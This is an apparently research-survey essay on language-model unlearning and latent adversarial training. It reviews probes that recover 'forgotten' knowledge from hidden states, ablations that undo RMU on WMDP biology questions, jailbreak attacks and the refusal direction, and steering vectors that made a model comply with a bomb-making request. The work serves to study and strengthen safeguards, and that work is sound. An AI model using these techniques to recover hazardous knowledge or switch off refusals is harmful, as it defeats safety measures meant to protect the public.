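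## Looking for unlearned knowledge in hidden states

Probing, unlike retraining, does not change the model being tested. Researchers run the unlearned model on questions about the forgotten material, record the hidden states at each layer, and train a small decoder for each layer to produce the correct answers from them. If a decoder answers questions that the model gets wrong, the hidden states may still contain information that no longer reaches the output.

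### Designing the probe

The simplest probe chooses among a few given answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) consider this test too weak. Unlearning can scramble the ranking of four tokens at one position, making a model fail every multiple-choice question, while its hidden states still contain enough information to write the answer out. Their decoders therefore generate answers instead of choosing from a list.

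Free generation is harder to score, because a model can guess some words without knowing the answer. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example of a model that has forgotten the occupations of an invented author's parents but still predicts six of the nine tokens in the answer, because words such as "was" and "a" are easy to guess. The score should therefore depend on the facts in an answer rather than its overall wording.

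A decoder can also memorise answers during its own training. Each of Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders starts as a copy of the model's output matrix, which has about 260 million entries in Llama-3.2-1B. They train it on 320 question-answer pairs from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and test it on another 80. Testing on held-out facts solves the problem only if the training and test questions share little information. Deeb and Roger (2024) built their retraining test around this requirement in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. TOFU has twenty questions per author, so a random split would let the decoder learn an author's birthplace from the training questions and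 use it to guess the author's nationality in the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't mention keeping each author's questions on the same side of the split.

Even with independent facts, a decoder may succeed without any leftover knowledge. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a linear probe recognised a class fairly well from the hidden layers of an image classifier that had never seen that class, presumably because features learned from other images were enough to separate it. Like relearning tests, probes therefore need a control model that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes such a control for its image classifiers. For a language model fine-tuned on invented facts, the model from before that fine-tuning is a readily available control.

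### Hidden-state leakage on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Reisizadeh and colleagues begin with a theorem about the model's last step, in which the output matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. Suppose moving the hidden state along a direction v raises all the scores equally. The probabilities then stay the same, as they do when the scores go from (3, 1, 0) to (5, 3, 2), so a model could store an unlearned answer along v without affecting its output.

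The theorem covers directions that almost cancel in this way. Let *s* be the most that a step of length 1 along v changes any score, after subtracting the best common shift. Let μ be the distance that the forgotten concept moves the hidden state along v, and let τ² be the variance of unrelated noise in that direction. If μ and the noise are normally distributed, then

information about the concept in the hidden state ≥ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/τ²)

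information about the concept in the output ≤ s² Var(μ)

With Var(μ) = 3, τ² = 1 and s = 0.1, the hidden state carries at least 0.69 nats (one bit) and the output at most 0.03 nats. The two bounds aren't strictly comparable, because only the second is conditional on the prompt. The first bound is also zero if the concept has only finitely many values, such as a list of possible answers. The argument about equal score shifts avoids both problems, but it shows only that a model can hide an answer this way, not that unlearning causes this.

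Reisizadeh and colleagues tested six unlearning methods: gradient difference (gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten plus ordinary training on other text), NPO, a simplified NPO, RMU, and two methods designed to make unlearning harder to undo, SURE and SAM. None of them uses LAT. They cite the LAT work of Sheshadri and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues but did not probe those groups' models.

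On TOFU, almost every method left a model that leaked more of the forgotten knowledge through its hidden states than through its answers. After NPO, SURE or SAM, Llama-2-7B scored at most 0.3 out of 100 for reproducing the forgotten news articles in MUSE, yet decoders recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (2005). After NPO, SAM and simplified NPO, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three.

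The type of probe can reverse the ranking of methods. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, RMU seemed to remove the most knowledge, with an accuracy of 31.2% compared with 41.6% for simplified NPO and 42.5% for NPO. Earlier linear probes had also found little in RMU's hidden states. But decoders that wrote free-form answers extracted more knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two.

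Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly make the output step insensitive to the forgotten knowledge instead of removing it from the hidden states. Their probes support the claim about the hidden states better than the claim about the output step. If a fact is readable at layer 28 but missing from the answer, it could have been lost in any later layer, and the experiments don't measure the sensitivity *s*. The experiments also lack a control model that never learned the facts. A decoder trained on 320 TOFU answers would get some other answers right by learning their style and typical content, so it is unclear how much of the measured leakage comes from memory.

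The team's own method, PARS, resembles LAT, but it uses decoders as attackers to read the knowledge from the hidden states, and it trains the model to make them fail. On TOFU, PARS lowered the score for forgotten answers from 26.7 to 13.0, slightly below simplified NPO's 15.6. The results table does not support the introduction's description of this as perfect forgetting. The introduction also reports an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 sampled answers, but in the table leakage falls only from 84.3 to 73.7.

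In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for knowledge without training a decoder. They subtract the hidden state for an anonymised version of each question from the hidden state for the original. If the model knows the subject, they expect these differences to point in similar directions. In ten models, the differences were much better aligned for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, who stand in for a subject that no model knows. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, so the TOFU differences might scatter even in a model that knew every author. The team also applied five unlearning methods, again without LAT. Putting examples in the prompt was less effective at making a model recall the subject when its differences were more scattered (a correlation of −0.51),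 although the direction of the relationship depended on the attack.

### How RMU hides knowledge

RMU minimises

‖h(forgotten text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(other text) − original h(other text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction of length 1, c is the distance to push along it, and α weights the second term. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the push lowers the model's confidence in each token it generates, so it writes wrong or meaningless answers. The paper also explains that RMU works poorly at later layers because hidden states there are longer, and the first term fails to converge once they are longer than c.

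If RMU reached its target exactly, it would erase the information from that layer onwards. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that the later layers would then receive the same vector for a father who was a florist and a mother who developed games. The first term of the loss is the distance from the average hidden state to the target plus the spread of individual states around that average. Differences between the facts can survive in the spread even when the average is on target.

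Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" when the context looks hazardous. This can hide information without deleting it. For example, suppose a hidden state is (3, 4, 0) and RMU adds (0, 0, 50). The next layer first rescales its input, here to length 5, which gives (0.30, 0.40, 4.98). The original content remains, at a tenth of its size. Setting the third coordinate to zero before rescaling restores (3, 4, 0).

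Arditi and Chughtai similarly ablated one direction throughout the model. This recovered much, but not all, of the lost knowledge, so they proposed that RMU also has a deeper effect.

Another reason to expect knowledge to survive is that RMU computes its loss at the chosen layer, so later layers receive no gradient from it. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), for example, the RMU experiments measure the loss at layer 7 and update only layers 5, 6 and 7. Any facts stored in later layers remain in the weights, but those layers no longer receive the input they need to recall them.

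### What LAT before the RMU layer should change

Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing the hidden states immediately before the RMU layer. To reach c·u despite the perturbation δ, the RMU layer would have to supply

update = c·u − h − δ

and so cancel the perturbation as well as the original content. A layer that did this perfectly for every δ up to length ε would send any two dangerous texts whose states differ by less than ε to the same vector. LAT should therefore reduce the spread around the target and leave less for a probe to read. It should also make the junk harder to avoid, since the attacker can try to make dangerous text look harmless to the RMU layer.

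However, although the attacker in LAT uses the model's output to choose δ, RMU's loss still depends only on the hidden state at the RMU layer. Knowledge stored in later layers should therefore survive, and removing the junk after the RMU layer might still recover it. This would fit Che and colleagues' finding that a model trained with RMU and LAT regained most of its lost accuracy under attack.

No published probe results seem to test these predictions. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared the two versions of RMU on the books in MUSE, but only by their outputs. The version with LAT scored lower on recall of facts from the books (6.0 instead of 10.9) and kept far more of its general usefulness (46.4 instead of 14.9). In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), a related method that trains RMU with random perturbations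 did little to stop direction removal, which raised biology accuracy to 58.1% with the method and 61.2% without it.

### Neurons that suppress and components that survive

Knowledge can also survive because unlearning adds something that opposes it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured this in Llama 3.2 3B with facts about celebrities. They scored each coordinate hᵢ of the model's internal vectors, which they call a neuron, by

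influence = hᵢ × (change in the answer's probability per unit change in hᵢ)

A positive score means the neuron supports the correct answer. If these neurons contribute 5 in total, unlearning could reduce their contribution to 1, or leave it at 5 and add neurons that contribute −4. The total is 1 in both cases, but in the second, disabling the added neurons restores the answer.

For most methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens are read, where they could cut the link between a person's name and the fact. Growth in negative influence is good evidence of suppression, but a fall in positive influence is weaker evidence of erasure. A probability close to zero changes little whatever a neuron does, so the neurons that support the fact score lower even if they are intact.

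Yang and colleagues then designed a method, SSIUU, that penalises growth in negative influence. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the SSIUU model answered 14.8% of the others correctly, compared with 48.1% for the gradient difference model. This supports their explanation, since preventing suppression made the knowledge harder to recover.

Xiao and colleagues also explain why unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. In their analysis, the squared change along a direction is proportional to the variance of the hidden states along it. A direction with a tenth of another's standard deviation therefore gets about a hundredth of the squared change. Any information about individual facts in the low-variance directions may stay almost unchanged, and a probe could still read it.

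To test whether the dominant directions matter more than others, the team excluded different sets of 32 directions from the unlearning loss. After retraining, accuracy on computer security was 31.6% when they excluded the dominant directions, 36.9% for middle-ranked ones and 37.6% for random ones. Excluding the dominant directions helped, but by less than the rise in accuracy during retraining suggests. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points in that model and by more than 17 in the other two, but those two started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

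LAT could affect both mechanisms. Its attacker can cancel the contribution of suppressing neurons, which favors weakening the supporting neurons, though adding more suppressing neurons would also lower the loss. The attacker can also move as far along a minor component as along a dominant one, so LAT may spread the effects of unlearning more evenly across components. Measuring influence and change along each component, with and without LAT, would test this.

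### Unlearning and obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define the difference through entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the answer. Unlearning succeeds if

entropy of the answer after unlearning ≈ entropy in a model trained without the fact

Obfuscation adds false or distracting facts, which shift probability to other answers and keep the entropy below its maximum. With four options, the maximum is 1.39 nats, reached when each has a probability of 0.25. A model that has learned a false answer might give it a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest equally, for an entropy of 0.43 nats.

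The team tests this by asking the same question in several forms. A model trained on false birthplaces for the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach may give the wrong town when asked where he was born, but still correctly answer yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau. The team's own method trains the model to give equal probabilities to all the options in multiple-choice questions about a person. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about the people it was supposed to forget.

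The definition rightly compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the fact, but it compares only their outputs. The method trains the model to produce flat probabilities, which it could do while keeping the answer in its hidden states. Two models can also have the same entropy but give different answers. A stricter definition would also require that no probe recover the fact more accurately from the unlearned model than from the model trained without it.

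### What a failed probe proves

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, read answers from every layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to earlier hidden states. They also removed one direction per layer, computed from the average difference between the original and unlearned models. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B. DPO here is safety training to refuse such questions:

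| Model | Normal answers | Logit lens, best layer | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 50.7% |

RMU had removed the most knowledge as measured by the logit lens, but removing directions restored all of its accuracy. A single average vector per layer can't supply the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. This recovery is also more complete than Arditi and Chughtai's, which suggests that at least part of the deeper effect they proposed came from their removing too little. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* likewise rates RMU as robust after testing its outputs, token scores and probes, none of which would reveal knowledge that the model has stopped recalling.

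A failed probe shows only that one kind of decoder, with a given amount of training data, could not read the answers from particular layers on particular prompts. A stronger decoder might succeed, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' did on RMU. The hidden states may also lack the answer because the model didn't recall it for that prompt, even though its weights still allow it to.

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to choose between the correct answer and a random alternative after gradient difference unlearning. In layers 18 to 27, the choices were right only about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing them would give 80%, so the hidden states still contained information about which answer was correct.

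The most informative way to run the test on a model unlearned with LAT would be to probe the model twice, once as it is and once after removing the directions that unlearning added. If the probes found the knowledge only the second time, LAT would have blocked its recall without deleting it.

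## Reading the perturbations found during training

LAT generates new perturbations at every training step and discards them after use. Reading them could show what the model's refusals depend on. For example, if a perturbation works by making a request look like fiction, the model probably represents the difference between fictional and real requests and uses it when deciding whether to refuse. If people can't interpret the perturbations, they may only be exploiting quirks of the network, and training against them is less likely to produce concept-like representations.

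People can inspect an adversarial image by eye, but a perturbation to a hidden state is a list of numbers. No published study seems to have translated LAT's own perturbations into terms people understand. The evidence comes instead from jailbreak prompts and steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour.

### From a vector to a description

Sheshadri and colleagues' attack computes a separate vector for every prompt token at each of four layers, so reading the perturbations for a 20-token prompt to Llama-3-8B means examining 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

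The simplest approach is to compare a perturbation vector with a direction whose role researchers already know, such as the refusal direction. The square of their cosine similarity is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.3 is much further from zero than would be expected by chance, but only 9% of the vector's squared length lies along the known direction.

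Researchers can also project a vector onto the vocabulary to see which words it promotes. The logit lens does this with the model's output matrix. The newer Jacobian lens uses the average effect that small changes at one layer have later in the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by grouping similar activations and largely ignoring the groups that give poor readings. Their lens still applies a single linear map at each layer, so it could miss effects that appear only when a perturbation is large.

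With targeted LAT, a projection may give a readable but trivial result. The attacker tries to make a particular harmful completion likely, and a perturbation at layer 30 of 32 can do this by promoting the completion's first words. Reading "Sure, here" from such a vector would show the attacker's target but not how the model represents harm.

A sparse autoencoder can break a perturbation into features, but researchers should encode the hidden state with and without the perturbation and subtract the results. Encoding the perturbation alone can fail because a feature activates only above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the hidden state and the perturbation each contribute 1.5, the feature activates only when the two are added together.

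Assogba and colleagues used this kind of comparison on jailbreak prompts. They averaged the SAE features over the words of a harmful request, then over the same words inside a jailbreak template, and kept the features that shifted consistently across 2,020 pairs. They could protect the model by reversing those shifts, but often had to change tens to hundreds of features. This is compatible with jailbreaks acting along one direction. The SAE's decoder is linear, so adding fixed amounts to a hundred features is the same as adding one vector to the hidden state, although fully describing that vector would take a long list of features.

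The most direct evidence comes from adding a vector to new prompts and reading what the model writes. New prompts are essential because the attacker optimised the vector to produce a particular answer to the original prompt.

### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues based ReFAT on a comparison between jailbreaks and the refusal direction. They attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, using GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded and computed, at the last token of the user's turn,

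shift = mean hidden state on successful jailbreaks − mean hidden state on the same requests without the jailbreak

In all three models, the shifts pointed against the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. The control was the difference between the average hidden states of two random groups of prompts, each mixing harmful and harmless ones. This pattern appeared at every layer except the earliest. Jailbreak prompts moved closer to harmless requests as they passed through the later layers.

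Surprisingly, such different kinds of text have a similar internal effect. But the comparison included only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that this shift separates success from failure. Failed attempts might move the hidden states just as far. Adding a long harmless passage to a request might also move its hidden states toward the harmless average, so both cases would be useful controls.

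To test causation, Yu and colleagues restored the refusal signal while the model processed successful jailbreaks:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h) + average component along r̂ for the original requests

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They report that this effectively disabled all four attacks.

The result shows that a normal refusal signal is enough to override these jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreaks worked by reducing that signal. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so restoring it might block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. Researchers could check this by applying the same edit to harmless requests. If the model still answered them, the edit would not simply be forcing it to refuse.

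Yu and colleagues may have run this check, but their description is ambiguous. They report that under the edit, Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, while Gemma-7B's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. Widespread refusals would have lowered both scores sharply. However, the scores are for the restoration according to the text, but for refusal feature ablation according to the table. Ablation would hardly affect harmless requests, because it sets the component to its average on such requests, so the scores support the causal argument only if the text is right.

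### Whether the refusal direction is the worst case

Yu and colleagues support their claim that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation by showing that it ranks high against 99 random vectors, but even a mediocre attack would rank as high.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. For small perturbations of equal length, the damage is roughly proportional to the cosine with the most damaging direction. If the refusal direction's cosine with that direction were only 0.1, roughly one random vector in ten billion would do more damage, so the refusal direction would almost certainly rank first out of 100. Yet a gradient search could find a perturbation ten times as damaging. A direction with a cosine of 1 would also rank first, so the test can't distinguish a moderately good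 attack from the best one. A better test would compare the refusal direction's damage with that of a PGD perturbation of the same length.

The printed formulas add some uncertainty. They define the safety score as the log probability of refusing divided by the log probability of complying, which makes a higher score mean a less safe model, although the paper treats it as the reverse. For example, if these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the score is (−0.11)/(−4.61) = 0.02. If an attack changes them to 0.1 and 0.5, the score rises to (−2.30)/(−0.69) = 3.3. The formula for the ranking also adds the refusal direction, whereas an attack should subtract it. These may only be slips in notation, since subtracting the log probability of complying, instead of dividing by it, would give a score that behaves as intended.

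The best-ranked directions also came from layers close to the output, so they may partly encode the opening words of a refusal rather than a judgement about harm.

None of these experiments examined perturbations from LAT. Yu and colleagues' ablation results hint that these perturbations mainly do something other than remove the refusal direction. If LAT's attacker had mainly been removing that direction, training should have made the model more resistant to its removal, as ReFAT did. Instead, the LAT model depended on its refusal direction about as much as the original model did. This evidence is indirect, and comparing the perturbations with the refusal direction would be a much better test.

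### Why an effective vector may be unreadable

LAT finds a new perturbation for each example, which may hide any meaning the perturbations share. Suppose each perturbation is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a prompt-specific part of length 5, and the prompt-specific parts point in unrelated directions. The cosine between a single perturbation and the shared part is 1/√26, or 0.20. Averaging 100 perturbations shrinks the prompt-specific part to a length of about 0.5 and raises the cosine to 0.89. Researchers should therefore read averages as well as individual vectors, taking the perturbations from comparable positions, such as the last token of each prompt.

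Very different vectors can also have the same effect. In an extreme case, described in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, the LessWrong user jacob g w started from one vector and searched for others that were perpendicular to it but had similar effects.

These vectors can't all lie close to a single "write code" direction, because the squares of the cosines between mutually perpendicular vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors shared the direction equally, each would have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Many different changes to the model's hidden states therefore seem to produce the same behaviour. A LAT attacker could likewise make the model comply by using a vector nearly perpendicular to the known refusal direction.

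Projection onto the vocabulary has a related weakness, because the words nearest to a perturbation may be unrelated to its effect. An early-layer perturbation might contain a component that the output matrix would map to "garden" but that later layers cancel. The logit lens would then show "garden" even though the model's answer had nothing to do with gardens. The attacker's loss depends only on the final output, so it doesn't penalize such components.

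### Recognisable behaviours found without labels

Despite these problems, a search similar to LAT's has found vectors that people can understand. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) looked for fixed-length vectors that most changed the activations at a later layer when added at an early one. They specified no target behaviour and did not train the model to resist the vectors.

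In one experiment, 32 perpendicular vectors were trained on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single prompt, a question about how to make a bomb. Most of the vectors only made the model rephrase its refusal, but two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it comply with the actual request.

The effects carried over to other prompts. With the fantasy vectors, the model also interpreted a question about mining for diamonds as one about a game. Subtracting one of the compliance vectors made it refuse to explain how to tie shoes. In a smaller model, a vector learned from one arithmetic problem made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems from 11% to 63%.

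The fantasy vectors show how a perturbation can defeat refusal by changing what a request seems to mean. LAT would train the model to refuse anyway, so the model might learn to ignore signs that a question is about a game, which would make its representation of harm less accurate.

Random vectors of the same length usually produced only rephrasings, so the search appears to find directions the model is unusually sensitive to. But Mack and Turner call this comparison a subjective impression, and they judged the vectors mostly by reading conversations. They also report failing to detect subtler backdoors. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* used a different search without labels, training 20 sets of add-on weights to change a Qwen model's behaviour. Five of the 20 corresponded to interpretable vectors, compared with four of Mack and Turner's 32.

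These successes don't show that LAT's perturbations are equally readable. Mack and Turner add the same vector at every token, while a LAT attacker can choose a different one for each token and layer. Their search has no target text, so it can't succeed just by promoting the first words of a chosen answer. Running their search on a model before and after LAT would be a useful experiment. If it found more recognisable behaviours afterwards, that would suggest LAT had made the model's representations more concept-like. If the vectors only had to be longer to have the same effects, LAT would just have made the model harder to perturb.

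### Whitened and universal perturbations

To whiten the hidden states in their Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues found the main directions in which the states varied across the original books and the generic rewrites. The attacker searched for a vector z in the whitened space, which they converted back to

δ = σ₁z₁u₁ + σ₂z₂u₂ + …

where uᵢ is a direction and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the hidden states along it. Limiting the length of z lets the attacker move further in directions where hidden states naturally vary more. The team hoped to find perturbations that preserved the meaning of a passage but stopped the model from recognising its connection to Harry Potter.

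Whitening doesn't guarantee natural perturbations. In 4,096 whitened dimensions, a hidden state typically lies about √4096 = 64 units from the average, but it should rarely lie more than 3 or 4 units away along any one direction. A perturbation limit of 6 units is less than a tenth of that typical distance, but it would allow a shift of six standard deviations along a single direction.

The team reported how well the model forgot, but not whether people could understand the whitened perturbations. The table shows familiarity with Harry Potter without and then with LAT, so each LAT model has a control that updates the same kind of weights:

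| Prompt | Ordinary perturbations | Whitened perturbations and add-on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish translation | 0.038 → 0.012 | 0.043 → 0.035 |
| Jailbreak | 0.066 → 0.034 | 0.052 → 0.050 |
| Summary of the books | 0.116 → 0.039 | 0.130 → 0.119 |
| Excerpt from the books | 0.032 → 0.028 | 0.095 → 0.083 |

Whitened LAT added little forgetting on most of these tests. However, MMLU scores rose slightly with it, from 43.2% to 44.0%, while ordinary LAT lowered them from 45.6% to 43.9%. The whitened attacks may have been too weak, or the add-on weights may have limited what the model could learn from them. Either could explain the results even if the whitened perturbations were no more meaningful than ordinary ones.

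Sheshadri and colleagues also speculate that universal perturbations, which are the same for every prompt, may be more interpretable and may better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted outputs. The averaging example gives a reason to expect this, because a universal perturbation can't depend on the details of one prompt. BEEAR's shared perturbation and ReFAT's refusal direction are both universal. ReFAT's direction is interpretable mainly because researchers computed it from prompts they had labelled as harmful or harmless. A universal vector found by an optimiser has no such labels. It only has to affect the network consistently, and it could do so through a regularity that people don't recognise.

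### Translating hidden states into sentences

Some newer tools describe hidden states in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Researchers could ask it whether a user's request is harmful, giving it first the original hidden state and then the perturbed one. The tool learns from activations paired with questions and answers, so it may be unreliable on perturbed states unlike its training examples.

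In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a hidden state into text and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

The team tested whether the descriptions were causally relevant by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the descriptions often contain false details about the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a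 claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true.

Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that can help with safety sooner. One reason is that newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

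LAT perturbations would be a harder test. Researchers could describe the hidden state h and the perturbed state h + δ and compare the two texts, but the descriptions could easily miss a small δ. If the reconstruction captures 70% of the variance, its mean squared error is the other 30%. A perturbation whose squared length is 3% of the variance is a tenth of that error. The tool also learns from hidden states produced by real text, so it might give a plausible but false description of an unnatural one. Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every hidden state to length 1, their tool can't detect whether LAT has enlarged the states.

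Researchers could check the descriptions by using the second half of the autoencoder to turn both back into hidden states, then adding the difference between those states to the model in place of δ. If this caused the same unwanted behaviour, the descriptions would have captured at least part of what made the perturbation work. Researchers should also repeat the test with descriptions of two unperturbed states, to check whether an arbitrary change of similar size has the same effect.

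## Testing whether the representations are easier to understand

Elimadi's experiment on GPT-2 Small is the closest controlled test of whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to understand. The attacker perturbed token embeddings and the training text came from the general web, so the experiment doesn't test LAT itself. But it compares the adversarially trained model with a copy that received the same training without the attacks, a control that most studies of LAT lack.

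### Two copies of GPT-2 Small

Both copies started from the released model, which has 124 million parameters, and trained on a billion tokens. The ordinary copy minimised the usual loss on the next token. The robust copy minimised

loss = ½ · loss on clean text + ½ · loss under attack

The attack took ten PGD steps and could move each token's embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding length. This limit grows with the embeddings, so the model couldn't weaken the attack by enlarging them all.

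Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the ordinary model had barely learned the main task. A model trained against a one-step attack was not robust. Its loss was 1.20 nats under that attack but 24.70 nats under the ten-step version.

The main task is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed the ball to", the model should favour "Anna" over "Tom". The ordinary copy did so on 99.6% of prompts and the robust copy on 99.4%, so a difference in skill can't explain differences between their mechanisms. The attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 nats and the robust copy's by 0.36.

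### Fewer features and a smaller reconstruction error

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream entering block 8 of the model's 12 blocks, with the same dictionary size and the same average number of active features for both copies:

| Measure | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 |
| Reconstruction error with hidden states scaled to equal length | 0.0877 | 0.0768 |
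| Features active during the task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that carry 90% of the influence on the answer | 343 | 276 |

Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the hidden state and the SAE's version of it. It was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, and the ranges across three SAEs per copy did not overlap. The gap widens to about 12% once all the states have the same length, so shorter hidden states can't explain it.

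A feature counts as active during the task if it activates on any prompt at one of the three name positions or at the final token. To estimate a feature's influence, Elimadi multiplies two quantities:

influence ≈ (change in the answer's score per unit of the feature) × (feature's value on the prompt − its value with the names swapped)

When features were ranked by the size of their influence, it took fewer of them to reach 90% of the total in the robust copy, so someone studying it would have fewer features to inspect. But those features made up a slightly larger share of its active features (23.1%, compared with 21.3%), so the influence was no more concentrated.

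As with Gorton and Lewis's image classifiers, reconstruction may be easier only because the hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions. Elimadi measured this by fitting a power law to the variance along each direction, ordered from largest to smallest:

variance along direction *i* ∝ *i*⁻ˢ

A larger exponent *s* means the variance falls off faster. Averaged over layers, *s* was 0.923 in the ordinary copy and 0.987 in the robust one. At those values, the 100th direction has 12% of the variance of the 10th in the ordinary copy and 10% in the robust copy. Elimadi treats this as confirmation that the robust copy's simplicity doesn't depend on the SAE. The faster falloff can also explain the lower reconstruction error, even if the features aren't cleaner.

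The lower feature count is similarly ambiguous. The prompts contain many different names, places and objects. A model that represented them in less detail would activate fewer distinct features across the prompts, but could still choose the right name.

Elimadi also deleted the 100 most influential features one at a time and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. If the robust copy's features were more selective, deleting one should shift the probabilities less. On the name task, the average shift was smaller for the robust copy with two of the three SAE seeds and larger with the third. The result was therefore inconclusive, although this measure comes closer than Elimadi's others to testing whether features are concept-like.

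### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that reproduces one of its behaviours. Elimadi represents GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs joined by 32,491 connections, called edges. A gradient-based method scores each edge by its estimated effect on which name the model chooses. The circuit keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, and every other edge carries the value it would have if the two names were swapped.

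Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit recovers:

F(k) = (circuit's score − score with names swapped) / (full model's score − score with names swapped)

The score is the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. If the full model scores 4, the swapped version scores −4 and the circuit scores 3.2, then F is 7.2/8, or 90%. Elimadi tested circuits of 16 fixed sizes and recorded the smallest that reached each level:

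| Faithfulness reached | Edges, ordinary copy | Edges, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a subgraph as a faithful circuit only at 85% or above. At 85%, the copies' circuits were the same size even though the robust copy's hidden states were easier to compress, so simpler representations did not guarantee a smaller circuit. But the robust copy's circuit was four times smaller at 90% and eight times smaller at 95%.

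The underlying faithfulness values make these ratios look less dramatic:

| Edges kept | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust copy | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the copies' faithfulness differs by only four percentage points. The fourfold ratio arises because the ordinary copy's faithfulness then rises so slowly that it doesn't reach 90% until 4,000 edges. The robust copy reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but falls to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust copy would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary copy 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

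### The seven-model sweep and a second corpus

The main pair belongs to a set of seven models, one ordinary and six trained with attacks of different strengths and weights. Four of the six passed Elimadi's check for gradient masking, and all four reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. Elimadi also trained a new pair on FineWeb, another collection of web text. The ordinary copy took 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%, while the robust copy took 1,000 and 2,000.

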